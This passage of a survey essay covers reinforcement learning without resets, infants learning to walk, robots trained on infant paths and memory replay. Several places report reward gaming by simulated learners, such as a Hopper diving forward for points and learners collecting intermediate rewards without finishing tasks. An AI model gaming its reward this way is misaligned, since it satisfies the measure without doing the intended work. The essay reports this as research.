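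The method doesn't solve the problem of the two doors. The reset policy learns from experience which states are dangerous, so early in training it can allow an irreversible action. The program therefore still requires a manual reset after repeated failures to return.

In another test, a simulated robot had to swing a ball on a string into a cup, and it could undo any mistake. A learner with only a forward policy and no resets still failed when tested with the ball hanging below the cup. Once this learner had caught the ball, it could earn the maximum reward by keeping it in the cup, so it stopped practising the catch. The version with a reset policy kept returning the ball to its starting position and learned to catch it.

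The learner failed only when the experimenters restarted it. It lacked practice from the starting position, and its reward did not encourage it to get any. The environment had no traps that could explain the failure. By the standard of a single life, the learner was doing well, because the ball was in the cup.

Returning to the start after every attempt can waste time. In *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL*, Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) therefore let the learner turn round early when it is confident of reaching its current destination, whether the goal or the start. Their confidence score is a number slightly below 1, raised to the power of the number of steps left. With 0.99, the score is 0.90 at ten steps from the destination and 0.13 at 200 steps. A higher score makes the learner more likely to turn round, so it spends more time in places it hasn't mastered.

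Patil and colleagues also found a fault in how some programs handled the switch between policies. If a program assumes that no reward follows a switch, the forward policy's values depend on when the reset policy takes over. Treating the task as continuing after the switch greatly improved performance, and their learner then matched or beat earlier methods on several robot tasks with very few resets. Rudin and colleagues corrected a similar error that arose when a simulated robot ran out of time.

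### A world that moves by itself

Other researchers changed the environment instead of the learning method. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) placed learners in an eight-by-eight grid where each could see only nearby squares. One task was to find lettuce and carrots and combine them into a salad, with a reward only for the finished salad. Learners trained with resets solved 12% of the test tasks, while those trained without resets solved none and often got stuck in corners or in places with no ingredients.

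The task was hard even with resets, where learners reached only 12%. Making the surroundings change by themselves helped much more. In the salad task, ingredients kept growing in random places, and in a hunting task, deer wandered about. In the comparison that Co-Reyes and colleagues single out, learners without resets reached 0% after training in unchanging surroundings and 70% after training in changing ones. Adding resets to the changing surroundings raised this to 95%. All tests took place in unchanging surroundings, so the skills learned in changing surroundings carried over.

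A learner in a corner of an unchanging grid keeps seeing the same things. If lettuce can grow anywhere, some will eventually appear beside the learner, which can then discover how to use it. Co-Reyes and colleagues call such changes a "soft" reset because they expose the learner to many situations without returning it to any particular one. But learners did worse when random events had a probability of 0.5 per step than when the probability was 0.1, because too much change made plans with many steps harder to carry out.

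Making the world easier at first also helped. In the hunting task, some deer walked towards the learner and were soon eaten, leaving only deer that ran away. In another task, factory workers brought materials to the learner at first and gradually stopped. Starting with an easier world worked better overall than adding rewards for intermediate steps, which learners sometimes learned to collect without finishing the task. Adding a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations was also less effective, and a learner with that bonus alone still struggled with the factory task.

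Most simulated tasks lack these features of ordinary surroundings. When a learner without resets fails in a grid that never changes, the lack of change may contribute as much to the failure as the lack of resets.

### One attempt, with earlier experience

Chen and colleagues studied a single-life learner, which has to complete a task only once, as a rescue robot in a damaged building would. It can use its data from a similar environment.

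Chen and colleagues found that continuing ordinary training during this one attempt worked badly. When the learner strayed into unfamiliar situations, it received no reward, and nothing drew it back to familiar ones.

The proposed solution, QWALE, encourages the learner to return to familiar states. It trains a classifier to distinguish states in the earlier data from those in the current attempt, and rewards the learner for reaching states that the classifier labels as earlier ones. Earlier states count for more if their estimated value is higher than the current state's. If the current state has a value of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, an earlier state with a value of 0.9 counts about twice as much as one with a value of 0.1. This draws the learner to familiar states that are also closer to success.

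QWALE was 20% to 60% more successful than the alternatives in four simulated settings, including a kitchen and a running robot. The result suggests that earlier experience can partly replace resets. But Chen and colleagues excluded traps, and QWALE relied on data collected beforehand, so we can infer little from the result about a learner that starts without data.

### Removing one thing at a time

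A reset in a typical robot simulation ends the episode and moves the body back to a starting position. Farrahi and Mahmood separated these two effects using soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that trains the policy to choose actions with high estimated values and rewards it for keeping its actions varied.

They first joined the episodes into one continuing stream but kept resetting the body. After they changed some reward functions, including the one that had led the Hopper to dive for reward, the learner did about as well as before and was less sensitive to the discount factor. Ending episodes had therefore contributed little by itself.

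The next experiments removed the resets that returned the body to its starting position at fixed times. In one task, a simulated two-joint arm had to touch a series of targets. The arm learned the task when it was reset every 50 steps. Without resets, most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly, and the arm visited a narrower range of positions, often staying still or pressing against the limit of a joint. A four-legged robot in a corridor likewise spent long periods motionless against a wall.

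The arm could have left any of these positions. To find out why it stayed, Farrahi and Mahmood removed the reward for varied actions and replaced the arm's value estimates with random ones. When they drew new estimates at every step, the arm kept moving and sometimes hit targets. When they kept one random set throughout, it soon stopped hitting any. In the version of their paper published in 2026, they conclude that the problem comes from value estimates that change too slowly, because the policy then repeats the same actions for too long. Resets had hidden this weakness by regularly moving the arm elsewhere.

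Simple changes to the method restored the lost performance. One rescaled the signals inside the network that estimates values, which makes extreme differences between states less likely. Another compared the average reward over successive periods of 100 steps and made the policy's actions more random whenever the reward had stopped improving. Penalising large movements, which might have kept the arm away from its limits, didn't solve the problem.

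The simulator still put a robot upright after a fall. Farrahi and Mahmood expected learning without that help to be much harder, and perhaps impossible with the existing rewards. Their results therefore explain why a learner stops exploring, but not how it might learn to recover from a fall.

### Learning on a real machine

Farrahi and Mahmood also tried their methods on a real robot arm, which had to keep a ball on a screen from dropping below a line. The method that adjusts the randomness of actions learned the task without timed resets, using the setting that had worked in simulation. Rescaling the network's signals had also worked in simulation, but on the real arm it caused an emergency stop every time. They show only one run of each method, which is weak evidence about which is better, but the result does show that a method that works in simulation can be unusable on a real robot.

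In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2025) trained a robot in one continuous session, with no resets, simulation or earlier data. Six flexible, motorised struts tilt a platform, and the controller must balance a sliding puck on it. Learning took as little as 15 minutes, or about 13,500 commands at 15 per second, compared with the 147 million simulated steps in the ANYmal run.

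The tasks are too different for a comparison of methods, and several features made this one easier. Walls kept the puck on the platform, so the robot couldn't lose it. The controller also had to choose only two tilt angles, which an approximate model of the platform converted into motor commands for each strut.

Even so, the puck could get stuck in a corner, where the robot learned almost nothing. This was a serious problem when the robot had to balance the puck at any chosen point. Avtges and colleagues solved it by setting targets near the centre at first and gradually including the rest of the platform. Without this sequence, learning was too unstable to succeed within a day of continuous operation.

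The machine also changed with use. After about 80 hours, a strut was 12 millimetres shorter than a new one and extended further for each turn of its motor. Avtges and colleagues also bent half of the struts until they buckled, or cut through half with bolt cutters. The controller still learned to balance the puck almost as well as on the intact platform. A learner that trains on its own body can thus adapt to damage that no designer has simulated.

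### Forgetting and the loss of plasticity

A long life brings problems that a 15-minute session doesn't. *Continual reinforcement learning* studies learners that keep learning as their tasks and surroundings change. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes an especially demanding version, in which the learner gets one uninterrupted life, isn't told when a task has changed, and has to keep learning throughout.

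Meinert and colleagues point out that resets can hide information. Suppose a learner uses up a food supply and an unannounced reset restores it. The food appears to return for no reason, so the learner can't discover the lasting effect of eating it. An unbroken stream of experience preserves such connections, even when an event becomes relevant only much later.

Learners in a changing world can fail in two opposite ways. In *catastrophic forgetting*, new learning damages an old ability that is still useful, as when a robot learns to walk on ice and can no longer walk on carpet. In *loss of plasticity*, the changes left by earlier learning make a network progressively worse at learning anything new. For example, the robot might practise on ice and carpet for so long that it can't learn to walk on sand.

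Learners that don't use neural networks can also forget. Suppose a berry is nutritious in summer and poisonous in winter, and a learner keeps a single value for eating it. To be right in winter, the learner has to overwrite what it knew in summer. Anand and Precup addressed this conflict by adding two estimates, one that changes slowly and retains what is usually true, and one that quickly adapts to current conditions. They tested this method in one uninterrupted run in which the rewards changed on a hidden schedule.

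Another remedy for forgetting is to store old experience and mix it with the new, as a method called CLEAR does. In tests that rotated through several tasks, CLEAR retained earlier skills and learned an additional task about as fast late in training as early on. These tests used ordinary episodes, which shows that forgetting is a problem for learners with resets too. In Montezuma's Revenge, Yin and colleagues observed that a learner that always started from saved states seemed to forget the opening.

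Loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes hard to train, doesn't depend on missing resets either. A reset doesn't change the network's weights, so it can't repair the network. One cause of the loss is that some units can end up giving the same output for every input, after which training no longer changes them. A method called *continual backpropagation* counters this by finding units that contribute little and giving them new random weights. The method's reinforcement learning tests also used ordinary resets.

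Some evidence suggests that learners can cope with change and missing resets at the same time. Meinert and colleagues describe a method by Lu and colleagues that kept simulated robots moving through several changes of target speed without a reset, although it started with a dataset and knew the reward function. As of October 2026, Meinert and colleagues knew of no published test in which one learner had all ten properties they consider desirable for a long life. These include abilities such as planning and active sensing, so a learner that lacks some of them may still be able to learn continually.

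### Which difficulties come from missing resets

The table groups the difficulties by whether a learner with resets also faces them. "Resets" here means restarts from a starting state unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Difficulty | With resets | What removes or reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss in a trap | Costs the rest of one episode | Outside help, or avoiding states with no way back |
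| Double sampling | Remains, unless the learner can also return to visited states | Several samples from one saved state |
| Too little practice at the hard part | Less common | A learned way back |
| Staying still or in a corner | Less common | More varied actions, changing surroundings, easier targets first |
| Diving and falling for points | Depends on being stood up again | A different reward function |
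| Forgetting | Remains | Stored experience, or separate slow and fast estimates |
| Loss of plasticity | Remains | New weights for units that contribute little |

Traps are the clearest difficulty caused by missing resets, because no amount of learning can recover what the learner has lost. The double-sampling problem comes from the lack of saved states, and restarting from the beginning doesn't solve it. It is less serious in practice, since many methods learn well without solving it.

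Removing resets exposed poor practice and poor exploration, which made skills harder to learn in the ball-and-cup, grid and arm tasks. Researchers overcame both problems without putting resets back, so much of the difficulty came from methods designed for episodes, or from surroundings in which nothing moved unless the learner moved it.

However, the researchers usually found the right changes by running many lives. Farrahi and Mahmood tried several settings in simulation before using one on the real arm, and Co-Reyes and colleagues compared several learning rates. Meinert and colleagues warn that choosing settings by the results of complete lives gives a learner information that it couldn't have if it had only one life. The designer of an experiment can therefore restart it as often as necessary to choose settings, even if the learner is never reset during a life.

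## How infants learn to walk in one life

An infant learns to walk within a single life. It can't live several lives and keep the settings that worked best, although evolution has already done some selection of that kind. Walking is one of the best-measured skills that people learn this way, largely because of the work of Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University.

### Seventeen falls an hour

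For about a century, researchers studied infant walking by having infants take continuous steps along a straight, even path. Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, instead recorded infants aged 12 to 19 months during free play. The infants averaged 2,368 steps, 701 metres and 17 falls an hour, although they moved only 32% of the time. In a digest of the study, the British Psychological Society extrapolated these figures to 14,000 steps and 100 falls in six hours, about half a toddler's waking day.

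At that rate, a toddler moves for about two hours a day, which adds up to roughly 15 days over six months. The simulated ANYmals needed a combined 34 days of movement to learn to cross rough ground, and the SONIC controller used 399 years.

Infants walk in short bouts, many too brief or irregular to count as the steady, alternating gait that earlier studies measured. *Variety Wins* (Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues, 2018) describes how infants curve, zigzag, double back, step sideways and backwards, and sometimes take several steps in a row with the same foot. They do this even on open floor. Lee, Cole and colleagues (2018) observed 97 infants both on a straight path and in free play. With experience, infants' steps become more regular, but their paths stay just as varied.

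Once infants begin to walk, they soon take more steps, go farther and fall less. Falls decline in the laboratory playroom, and *How do novice and improver walkers move in their home environments?* found the same decline in videos from infants' homes.

*How Do You Learn to Walk?* found that new walkers went farther and faster than expert crawlers and fell about as often. An expert crawler who gives up crawling becomes a clumsy walker, but walking is a better way to get across the room almost from the start.

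### Repetition without repetition

The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein noticed that a skilled blacksmith hits the same spot repeatedly, although the arm and hammer move differently with each stroke. He described good practice as "repetition without repetition", which means solving a problem again and again by methods that change and improve, instead of repeating one solution (*The Co-ordination and Regulation of Movements*, quoted in brettworks, *Notes On Practice As Repetition Without Repetition*, 2022).

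A toddler who keeps walking to the sofa, for example, solves the same problem each time but starts from a different spot, with a different foot forward and perhaps a toy in one hand. A language model that samples 16 answers to one prompt also varies its solutions, but it starts from the same state each time. The Brute, which memorised Atari games, repeats both the starting state and the solution.

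*What Is Repeated in a Repetition?* argues that exact repetition might be bad practice for people because learning a movement depends on working out what to do, and performing the same movement repeatedly undermines this mental work. An infant at play could hardly avoid the work, since the step it just took rarely fits the next situation.

### A body that keeps changing

The infant's body changes too. *Learning to Move* (Adolph, 2008) reports that weight nearly quadruples and height doubles in the first two years, and that infants can grow one or two centimetres overnight. Even a nappy or a thick carpet alters their balance. *Learning to Move in a Changing Body in a Changing World* (Cole and Adolph, 2023) describes such variability as normal for infants of all species.

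This limits how far an infant can compare one attempt with another. Holland's assumption of temporal stability, that the same treatment has the same effect at any time, nearly holds for two steps a second apart but not for two steps a month apart. An infant can therefore roughly repeat an attempt within a few minutes of play, but a fact such as "this slope is too steep for me" soon goes out of date.

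Adolph argues that infants learn how to find out what they can currently do. She calls this *learning to learn*, a phrase from the psychologist Harry Harlow. At the top of a slope, an experienced infant looks, sways, feels the surface with a foot, tries alternatives, and then decides.

To test this idea, Adolph and her collaborators placed infants in front of slopes, gaps and bridges they would not have met at home. The researchers varied the difficulty from trial to trial and compared what each infant attempted with what that infant could manage. In their first weeks of crawling or walking, infants went straight down slopes that were too steep for them. After more weeks of everyday experience, they went down the safe slopes and refused the risky ones. Experience predicted this change better than age did. *Variety Wins* reports that experienced walkers can tell safe slopes from risky ones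 to within two degrees and can judge gaps and drop-offs to within a centimetre.

In one experiment, infants wore shoulder packs filled with either feathers or lead. The lead reduced the steepest slope they could walk down by four or five degrees. Experienced walkers adjusted their judgement to match, so an infant who would attempt slopes up to 20 degrees with feathers might attempt slopes only up to 16 degrees with lead. An infant who had memorised a limit of 20 degrees would have attempted a 20-degree slope with either pack.

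Infants also invented solutions. They slid down slopes sitting, backwards or head first. Researchers gave them a wobbly rubber handrail on a narrow bridge and expected it to be useless, but most infants found a way to use it, such as leaning back like a windsurfer.

### What crawlers have to learn again

This flexibility largely disappears when infants change posture. New walkers avoided a 36-degree slope when the researchers tested them on hands and knees, then tried to walk down the same slope moments later. Adolph (2000) found the same pattern in nine-month-olds reaching across gaps. They avoided risky gaps while sitting, which was familiar, but repeatedly fell into them while crawling, which was new. Infants who could walk only by holding furniture judged precisely how far they could stretch across a gap in a handrail, yet stepped into a 90-centimetre gap in the floor.

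These results rule out two simple explanations of why infants avoid drop-offs. Infants who had become afraid of heights, or had learned that bodies need ground beneath them, would have avoided the drop in every posture. Adolph's explanation is that each posture requires a different way of balancing, with different muscles, a different view and different sensations. A crawler knows how much sway is safe on four limbs, but that is little help in judging how much is safe on two feet.

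What infants learn in one posture may sometimes carry over to the next. In an experiment with a squishy foam pit, some infants learned to avoid the pit after repeated falls, and they kept part of what they had learned from crawling when they began to walk. Others kept falling in. But on slopes and gaps, Adolph found no transfer from an old posture to a new one within a session, and infants took just as long to learn the second time.

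An infant therefore has to go through the dangerous early stage of learning more than once. Caution learned while crawling does not prevent falls when the infant starts to walk, so those falls need to cause little harm.

### What a fall costs

Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *Walking and falling* that infants rarely cry after a fall and are playing again within two seconds. They move as much after a fall as before it, and don't avoid the place or toy involved. The Purdue University Human Motor Behavior Group found that infants who fall while holding a toy are less likely to land on both hands, but neither the infants nor their caregivers seemed to find these falls worse than other falls.

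Parents hardly notice most falls. In the interview *Karen Adolph explains how we develop our ability to move* (Middlebrooks, 2024), Adolph recalled asking parents to write down every fall. Their diaries averaged 1.2 falls a month, but video showed new walkers falling about 35 times an hour.

Infants are short, light and slow, so their falls release about an eighteenth of the energy they would at an adult's size and speed. Infants also take quick steps to recover, grab furniture, bend their knees and put out their hands. Their hands, legs and bottoms usually hit the floor first, and body fat and muscle absorb some of the impact, so falls rarely break their flexible bones.

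Ossmy and colleagues arrange the consequences of infants' falls as a "pyramid of pain". Fewer than 10% of falls cause fussing or concern. About 30% of infants have a fall that their caregivers still remember months later, 3% have one that needs medical attention, and about three in a million die from one.

When a child falls dozens of times a day, even a tiny risk per fall can account for most injuries. *Mechanisms and Severity of Injuries in Infants and Children <2 Years* (2026), which covers 30 years at a European trauma centre, attributes 77.9% of injuries to falls. Many of these injuries, however, come from falls unlike those of an infant learning to walk. The study cites earlier work in which babies under one most often fell because a caregiver dropped them or tripped while carrying them, and older children most often fell from furniture.

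### How far a padded infancy resembles a reset

A reset removes the consequences of a mistake, and padding and supervision reduce them for an infant. The learner facing the two doors needed either a way to undo its mistake or some help. A toddler on a carpet with a parent nearby usually has both. The parent can lift the child out of a corner, as a researcher rescues a stuck robot, and a gate blocks the stairs, where a mistake might be permanent.

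However, a reset can undo any accident after it happens, while padding and gates must be in place beforehand. They protect a child only from dangers that somebody foresaw or impacts that a small body can absorb, and a child who falls from a balcony cannot be returned to the state before the fall.

Infants also don't get the other benefits of resets. A toddler who trips can't return to the moment before and try the other foot, and its balance doesn't improve when other toddlers fall. After a fall, the toddler has to get up, which is useful practice. The ANYmal simulator put fallen robots back on their feet, so they didn't get this practice.

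This protection is also temporary. Ossmy and colleagues point out that people who learn to ski or speak a second language later in life face higher physical and social penalties for mistakes. If mild consequences matter as much as they suggest, infants learn well partly because they learn at an age when mistakes do little harm.

### Robots trained on infants' paths

Observation can't establish that winding paths or falls with little consequence help infants learn to walk. Any extra training that researchers gave an infant would be tiny compared with everyday practice. A clean comparison would require the same baby to learn to walk under one condition and then start afresh under another, which is impossible. This is Holland's fundamental problem again. Adolph's group turned to simulated robots because researchers can reset them as often as they like.

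*Variety Wins* used a simulated Nao, a humanoid robot 57 centimetres tall. Its walking engine, a ready-made program that calculates where to put the feet, had more than 40 settings, such as the maximum step length and how high to lift each foot. The initial settings produced a stable but slow walk. Training tuned 25 of the settings to make the robot walk faster and fall less.

One team of robots trained on an hour-long course assembled from the paths of 15 infants. Other teams trained on straight lines, circles or squares, and one team kept its initial settings. The teams differed only in how they walked. Each pair of teams played 1,000 matches of simulated eleven-a-side football.

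| Training path | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' paths | 2,888 | 1,037 | 75 |
| Squares | 1,898 | 1,769 | 333 |
| Circles | 1,696 | 1,514 | 790 |
| Straight lines | 611 | 1,094 | 2,295 |
| No training | 0 | 400 | 3,600 |

The infants' paths clearly gave better results, but several things could explain this. Football requires quick turns and steps in every direction, so the infants' paths resembled the test more closely than straight lines did. The infant course also contained an hour of walking, compared with a minute and a half for the ten straight walks.

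A second tournament helps with the last objection. Ossmy and colleagues sorted 75 other infants into five groups by how much their paths varied in shape, direction, length and number of stops. They combined each group's paths into an hour-long training course for one team. The team whose course varied most across all four features won 3,420 of its 5,000 matches and lost 54. Even the weakest team trained on infant paths did far better than the team trained on straight lines, which never scored a goal.

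The results are less certain than the large number of matches suggests, because the paper lists only one final group of settings for each course. The matches measure precisely which of those settings produce better football, but not how much the settings would change if the training were repeated.

### Varying the penalty for a fall

*Walking and falling* used a similar robot to study how severely a learner should be punished for falling. Ossmy and colleagues trained it on each of the five infant courses with five penalties: 0, 2.5, 5, 10 and 500 points per fall, where 5 was the usual value. They then tested each version on all five courses. They ran 100 independent simulations for each combination, for a total of 5 × 5 × 5 × 100 = 12,500.

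The robots trained with no penalty for falling walked farthest and improved most, both on the course they had trained on and on new ones. Those trained with the 500-point penalty did worst. Lower penalties helped more on new courses than on familiar ones. The robots trained without a penalty improved most even though the measure of improvement subtracted the usual five points per fall for every robot.

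The effect was consistent but small. The published statistics imply that the penalty explained about 1.4% of the variation in how far the robots walked on familiar courses. Most of the remaining variation was between simulations with the same course and penalty.

Even with no penalty for falling, the robots had a reason to stay upright. They earned points for covering distance and extra points for arriving early, and a fall slowed them down. This may explain why the result differs from Farrahi and Mahmood's, whose simulated Hopper dived forward for points until they penalised falls. Falling didn't slow the Hopper down, because the simulator stood it up again. If falling already slows a learner down, an additional penalty may mainly discourage it from trying movements that would eventually work.

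Learning to walk is closer to learning along a single life than to learning from many rollouts of the same state. A fall delays infants, and they have to get up by themselves. Adolph pointed out to Middlebrooks that new walkers can fall just from turning their head or lifting an arm. An infant that treated such a fall as a serious warning might learn never to turn its head.

Both studies leave out most of what a new walker has to learn. The robots could walk before training, and the researchers tuned only 25 settings in one study and 24 in the other. An infant has to learn to stand, balance and coordinate its legs while its body grows. The results support variety and mistakes with minor consequences as ways to improve an existing walk, but they provide little evidence about how a learner starts walking.

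### Cassie on the infants' obstacles

*Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants* (Crowley, Cole and colleagues, 2025) made a more demanding comparison by testing a simulated two-legged robot, Cassie, on the same kinds of slopes, drop-offs, gaps and bridges used to test infants. Unlike the Nao's walking engine, Cassie's controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. One part had learned to walk on flat ground and stayed fixed. A second part received the exact height of the ground up to 1.5 metres ahead and learned to correct the first.

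Crowley and colleagues compared several kinds of training. The standard course contained flat ground, hills, ridges, blocks and stairs. A second course mixed the four test obstacles, and a third combined all of these. Four specialist controllers each trained on one obstacle. They then tested Cassie 50 times at each of 101 levels of difficulty, or 5,050 times per obstacle, whereas an infant gets tired or fussy after a few dozen trials.

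The specialist did best on every obstacle. Lack of practice can't explain this, because the controller that trained on all four obstacles had 27,500 rounds on each, compared with 20,000 for a specialist. On gaps, no controller trained on a varied course did better than the one trained only on flat ground. Crowley and colleagues conclude that variety may have kept Cassie from learning the best strategy for each obstacle, or that Cassie needed longer training or a larger network.

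This seems to contradict *Variety Wins* because the two studies tested different abilities. The football robots had to use their walking skills in a situation that none of them had trained for. Cassie's specialists faced the same obstacle in training and testing, so their success doesn't show that they could cope with anything else. Training only on the tested obstacle may produce better results on that obstacle than broader training would.

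The infants and Cassie also faced different kinds of variety. All the infants' paths called for versions of one skill, walking and turning on level ground, whereas Cassie had to brake on a slope, launch itself across a gap and place its feet carefully on a bridge. When a single network learns all of these, a change that improves one may make another worse, so variety is more likely to help when the situations share a solution.

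Infants manage this harder kind of variety. After several months of ordinary walking, they slow down and shorten their steps before each of these obstacles, although they have never practised on them. According to Crowley and colleagues, repeated practice on a slope doesn't teach infants to adjust in advance this way. Cassie put its last foot closer to the edge before harder obstacles, about 8 centimetres from a high drop-off compared with 15 centimetres from the easiest obstacle. But it hardly slowed down, going from about 0.83 metres per second at the easiest level to 0.76 halfway up the scale.

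Cassie could detect an obstacle almost two seconds before reaching it, so it had time to slow down. The reward more likely explains why it didn't. Cassie received a command to walk at 0.8 metres per second on the test obstacles and lost reward whenever its speed differed from the command. Suppose that slowing down before a gap reduces the reward by 5 points but raises the chance of a safe crossing from 70% to 80%. If a safe crossing earns 30 points, the higher chance adds only 3 points on average, so training will discourage slowing down. Crowley and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed command may have kept Cassie from discovering the infants' strategy, and suggest relaxing it in future work.

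They also suggest that infants do better because they are learning to learn instead of "responding solely to rewards". The experiment can't separate that explanation from the simpler one, because Cassie was rewarded for walking at a constant speed and infants aren't. A fairer test would be to let Cassie choose its own speed, train it to walk through everyday clutter, and then check whether it slows down at its first steep slope.

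## What organisms have in place of branches

Organisms can't return to an earlier state, so they don't have branches of the kind a simulator provides. But they can still learn about actions they didn't take by replaying memories, imagining alternatives, finding out what a declined option would have yielded, watching others, and inheriting the results of earlier lives. These substitutes differ mainly in how much of the information comes from the world and how much the learner has to supply.

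### Replay in the hippocampus

The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, contains *place cells*, each of which is most active when the animal is in a particular spot. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire in order. When it stops, the same cells often fire in sequence again, this time all within a fraction of a second. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) reviews the evidence that this *replay* preserves memories and supports decisions, and points out several inconsistencies in the data.

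Suppose a rat finds food at the end of a corridor. The food is direct evidence only that the last step was good. By replaying the route backwards in memory, the rat could raise its estimate of each earlier step's value without running the route again.

*Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay* (Mattar and Daw, 2018) proposed a theory of which memory is most worth replaying at a given moment. Each replayed step uses a model of the environment to update the estimated value of one action in one state, as *Exploring replay* explains. The benefit of an update is its *gain* multiplied by its *need*. Gain is the extra reward the animal would collect from that state by choosing better there. Need is how often the animal can expect to be in that state, with early visits counting for more. For example, an update at a nearby junction with a gain of 4 and a need of 0.5 has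 a benefit of 2, so it is replayed before an update at a distant junction with a gain of 10 and a need of 0.1, which has a benefit of 1.

Need is high for places just ahead, so an animal about to set off should replay the path in front of it. An animal that has just eaten should replay backwards from the food, because gain is high for the steps leading to a newly found reward. A simulated agent that chose memories this way produced sequences that resembled real replay. However, Mattar and Daw present the theory as an account of which memories would be best to replay in principle, not of how a brain finds them. The exact gain of a replay is hard to know before it happens.

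It is less clear that animals use replay to plan. In *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch in the Content of Awake Hippocampal Replay*, Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry (2017) found that replay just before a run or just after arrival at a reward tended to follow the animal's current path, and that this replay predicted more accurate choices later. This is only a correlation, and an attentive animal might both replay more and choose better.

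*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* reports less encouraging results from four rats in a maze with safe arms and shock arms. Nearly all replay took place at the main reward site, where the rats had to wait ten seconds after each trial, and it favoured neither kind of arm. Only two rats showed any replay just before entering an arm. One of them replayed a shock arm twice and then took the safe arm. The other twice replayed a shock arm followed by a safe one, as if comparing the two, but the experimenters had given it no choice of arm on those trials.

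Other recordings show stronger signs of deliberation. Rats sometimes pause at a junction and look one way and then the other. When Johnson and Redish recorded place cells during such pauses, the activity represented positions ahead of the rat, first down one arm and then down the other. *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making* cites these recordings as evidence of mental simulation in rats searching mazes for food.

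*Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found both patterns in people. Before a choice, people replayed possible paths more when planning was more useful. After feedback, when no choice was coming up, they tended to replay paths they had recently visited less often, which may help preserve those memories.

Replay may also combine experiences that never occurred together. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, people learned which first choice led to which second stage, and later learned that the second-stage rewards had changed. To find the new best first choice, they had to combine the two memories. Replay can therefore produce a plan that nobody has tried, but it relies on facts the learner has already encountered. If food has been moved without the learner seeing it, replay will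 still raise the value of the path to the old location.

### Acting in thought

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *Popperian creatures* for animals that test actions in thought before trying them. The name comes from Karl Popper's remark that such testing lets our hypotheses die in our stead. A Popperian creature at the top of a cliff can reject jumping even if it has never fallen.

According to *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024), imagining what would have happened otherwise takes a mental model of the world, the ability to change something in it, and the ability to work out what would follow. In the experiments in *What would have happened?* (Gerstenberg, 2022), people watched one ball collide with another and judged whether the first had caused the second to go through a gate. A computer model that removed the first ball and ran a slightly noisy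 physical simulation closely matched people's judgements about what would have happened without that ball.

People may also simulate reaching goals they weren't pursuing. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people replay experience from one task and, from there, simulate another task that was available at the time. For example, someone who passes a bakery on the way to the post office might later work out how to get to the bakery.

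A card game shows how well people can learn from alternatives when they know the rules. In *Good and consequential counterfactual outcomes are prioritized during learning*, Nussenbaum and Daw (2025) had 69 young adults play against a series of computer opponents. On each turn, the player and the opponent each chose one of five cards. Every pairing had a fixed payoff between −2 and +2 points. For example, Water beat Fire, and Fire beat Grass. Each opponent played certain cards more often, and its deck was set in advance, so it never reacted to the player.

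The players first completed 200 practice trials to learn the payoffs. By the end, when they could see the opponent's card before choosing, they earned an average of 1.81 out of 2 possible points per trial. They then played eight games of 20 turns, each against a new opponent whose card they couldn't see in advance. They averaged 6.26 points per game, or 0.31 per turn, compared with zero for random play. They had mostly learned the payoffs in practice, but they still had to learn what each opponent tended to play.

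Once a turn was over, a player knew the opponent's card and could work out what each of the other four cards would have earned. To find out whether players used this information, Nussenbaum and Daw fitted a learning model to their choices. The model moves the value of the chosen card a fraction of the way towards the points it earned, and this fraction is called the *learning rate*. It also moves the values of the other cards towards the points they would have earned, at a rate that may differ. For example, if the learning rate is 0.4 for chosen cards and 0.2 for the others, the value of an unchosen card that starts at 0 and would have earned 2 points rises to 0.4.

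All four groups of unplayed cards had learning rates above zero. Players learned more from cards that would have done better than their own than from cards that would have done worse. Among both the better and the worse cards, they learned most from the extreme ones, worth +2 or −2. This is roughly what a learner should do if it has time to consider only a few alternatives. However, the learning rates come from a model of people's choices and don't measure their thoughts, so some of the pattern could come from a simpler habit, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last card.

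Imagination helped much less when people didn't know the environment. In *Learning to Plan from Actual and Counterfactual Experiences*, Yang and Gerstenberg asked people to guide a character across a grid of 24 tiles. Safe tiles were always sand, while unsafe tiles were quicksand on 80% of trials. People saw what a tile was only when the character stepped on it. After each trip, some participants planned a better route for that trip but weren't shown how it would have gone.

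The imagined routes contained fewer unsafe tiles than the real ones, so the participants took the exercise seriously. But in studies of 60 and 98 people, those who imagined alternatives did no better on later trips than those who only made the trips. In the larger study, they were also no better at marking the unsafe tiles on a map. A small benefit could go undetected in groups this size, but there is good reason to expect little. If half the tiles are unsafe, a tile that has appeared as sand once still has a one-in-six chance of being unsafe. A second real visit that showed sand would reduce this to about 4%, but an imagined visit can't change it.

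### Learning from events that never happened

Imagined events can change preferences even when they carry no information about the world. Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, asked 49 people to name acquaintances and selected the ones each participant felt most neutral about. Participants repeatedly chose between two acquaintances, then imagined a specified encounter with the one they had chosen. The encounter was either pleasant, such as the acquaintance wishing them a happy birthday, or unpleasant, such as the acquaintance returning their bicycle broken. Encounters were pleasant 80% of the time for some acquaintances and 30% for others.

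Participants came to choose the first group more often and liked them more afterwards. A simple learning rule explained their choices best. It takes the difference between how pleasant an imagined encounter was and how pleasant the participant expected encounters with that person to be, and moves the expectation towards the new rating. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain area involved in learning from real rewards, followed the size of this difference.

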